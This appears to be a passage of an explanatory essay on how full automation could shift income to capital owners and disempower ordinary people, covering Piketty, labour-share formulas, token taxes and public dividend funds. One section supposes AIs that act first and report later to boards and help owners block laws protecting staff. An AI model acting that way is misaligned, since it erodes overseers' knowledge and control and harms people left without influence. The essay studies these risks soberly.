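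Human owners could also afford to live well without falling far behind. Suppose automated funds reinvest 99% of their returns, while human owners earn the same returns, reinvest 95% and spend the other 5% on themselves. By the time the funds are 10,000 times as rich, the human owners are

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

times as rich. Their wealth relative to the funds has fallen by less than a third, even after such enormous growth. Competition alone would therefore take a very long time to squeeze out owners who could keep their property and invest it well.

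Keeping control is harder than keeping wealth. A company's managers already know far more about it than its shareholders do, and the gap would be much wider if the managers were AIs making thousands of deals a minute. Shareholders could vote to replace the directors, but might have to ask another AI whether they should. They might get rich from companies whose decisions they could neither understand nor influence.

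Many people also own no shares, so they would have influence only through their votes. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, even indirectly, and that about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned.

### What would happen to workers' share of income

The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth tends to become more and more concentrated. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without workers to hold them, so when the rich built up capital, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. But robots that can do everything a worker can don't need workers to operate them, so capital could keep growing without raising wages, and its share of income would approach 100%.

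The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If income came only from capital, it would be at least roughly as unequal as wealth is now. That would put the coefficient near 0.75 or higher, compared with the highest national figure on record of 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving would widen the gap further, and poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, combining foreign machines with cheap local labour.

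The economist Brian Albrecht responds in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the argument involves many separate questions, including how fast machines wear out. In the tax example, capital earns 360. If 240 of that went to replacing worn-out machines, the owners would have only 120 left to spend or save, and wages would be 25% of the remaining income instead of 10% of the total.

Trammell himself examined a different objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Even when machines can play music perfectly, some people will pay to hear a human play, because the human is part of what they want. He shows with a simple formula that even a mild preference of this kind could keep wages high. Suppose a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work is

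10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction, but people get tired of having more of them. Prices reflect the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for the goods and e^(−L) for the work. If L stays at 1, workers' share of spending changes as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Workers' share of spending |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
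| 10 | 99% |

At K = 10, machine-made goods are so plentiful that they cost almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes to people such as performers and carers.

Trammell nevertheless expects workers' share of income to fall towards zero. Beaches and minerals would stay scarce too, and rich people would compete for them. Armies, lawyers and advertisers could always use more machines to beat their rivals. Some people might spend without limit on longer lives or on charity. Time is also scarce, so even a free concert might lose its audience to better machine-made entertainment. Wages could still rise while workers' share fell, if total income grew faster than wages.

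If Trammell's formula turned out to describe people well, governments would still need workers' taxes. But workers would have less leverage than one would expect from their income, because strikes by workers such as musicians wouldn't interrupt essential services such as electricity.

### Whether loyal AIs would stop it

Suppose 1,000 firms could each save $3 million by replacing their staff. Each replacement would also weaken ordinary people's influence, a harm we can value at $10 million, spread evenly among the 1,000 owners. An AI loyal only to its owner would recommend the replacement, because it would save her $3 million and her share of the harm would be only $10,000. If all 1,000 owners followed this advice, each would save $3 million but bear $10 million of harm.

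An AI that cared equally about all the owners would advise against it, since the harm is greater than the saving. But if only its firm held back, that firm would have higher costs than its rivals and might go out of business. In a competitive market, benign AIs can protect people only if most firms use them or a rule binds the rest.

Loyal AIs might help create such a rule. Each owner would be $7 million better off if nobody replaced their staff, so her AI could advise her to support a law against replacing staff and could negotiate the details with the other AIs. Critics of Critch's story add that a truly loyal AI would warn its owner long before a disaster. A few governments have the power to regulate the largest companies, and the leaders of those governments also want to survive.

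This is a good argument against expecting extinction, because hardly any owner would want it and a loyal AI would have no reason to hide the risk. It is a much weaker argument against expecting an outcome in which the owners do well and everyone else loses influence. In the example, the harm falls on the owners. If it fell on the staff instead, the owners would have no selfish reason to want a law against it, and their loyal AIs might help them block one. The staff could have loyal AIs too, but perhaps cheaper ones.

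Competition can also weaken people's control over an AI that remains loyal to them. A board that approves every important decision will fall behind one that only reads a monthly summary, so it may tell its AI to act first and report later. The AI would still be obeying its instructions, but the board would know less and less about what it was doing.

### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the people who would fight back. He expects strikes, new political movements and sudden changes of opinion, and he argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists. Similarly, customers who think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

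The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is some evidence for this. After 148 days, the writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed them. English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s had less bargaining power, and Parliament sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

Resistance is therefore likely, but it may work only early on, while firms and governments still depend on the people resisting. Gradual change would give people time to organise, but it could also keep them from seeing a reason to, especially if goods were getting cheaper and most people still had jobs.

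### Taxes on AI and shares for everyone

Governments could not simply raise taxes on wages to make up for a shrinking workforce. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. In the tax example, α rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from 46% of GDP to less than 10%.

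Irwin and colleagues therefore want researchers to study a tax on AI use. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and they would pay a percentage of that charge in tax. The firms that run the computers would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify it, they would use an average figure or inspect the model itself. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also get some.

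The token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountant with an AI would not pay it, so the tax would do little to save her job. Users could also avoid it by running a model on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax might slow innovation and that the countries where AI companies are based might block it.

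Even a tax without these problems would not restore people's influence. In the tax example, the government already has four times as much revenue as before, but that revenue no longer comes from workers. Taxing AI more would make the government even less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that any redistribution by the state carries this danger. They suggest using some of the money to keep people working in important roles, but a country that did so could fall behind others that didn't.

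Trammell and Patel believe that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. If the tax weren't worldwide, owners could move their capital to wherever taxes were lowest. Every country would gain by undercutting the others, so it would be hard to get countries to agree on a tax and even harder to get them to keep to the agreement.

Giving everyone shares in AI companies would make people less dependent on the government, since the income would be their own. But they might sell the shares. In 1992 Russia began giving each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of businessmen soon owned much of the country's industry.

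A public fund could prevent this by paying everyone a dividend and not letting them sell their stake. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in such a fund and has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help fill a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. A constitutional right to the dividend would be harder to cut, but people would have a better chance of winning one while the government still needed their taxes.
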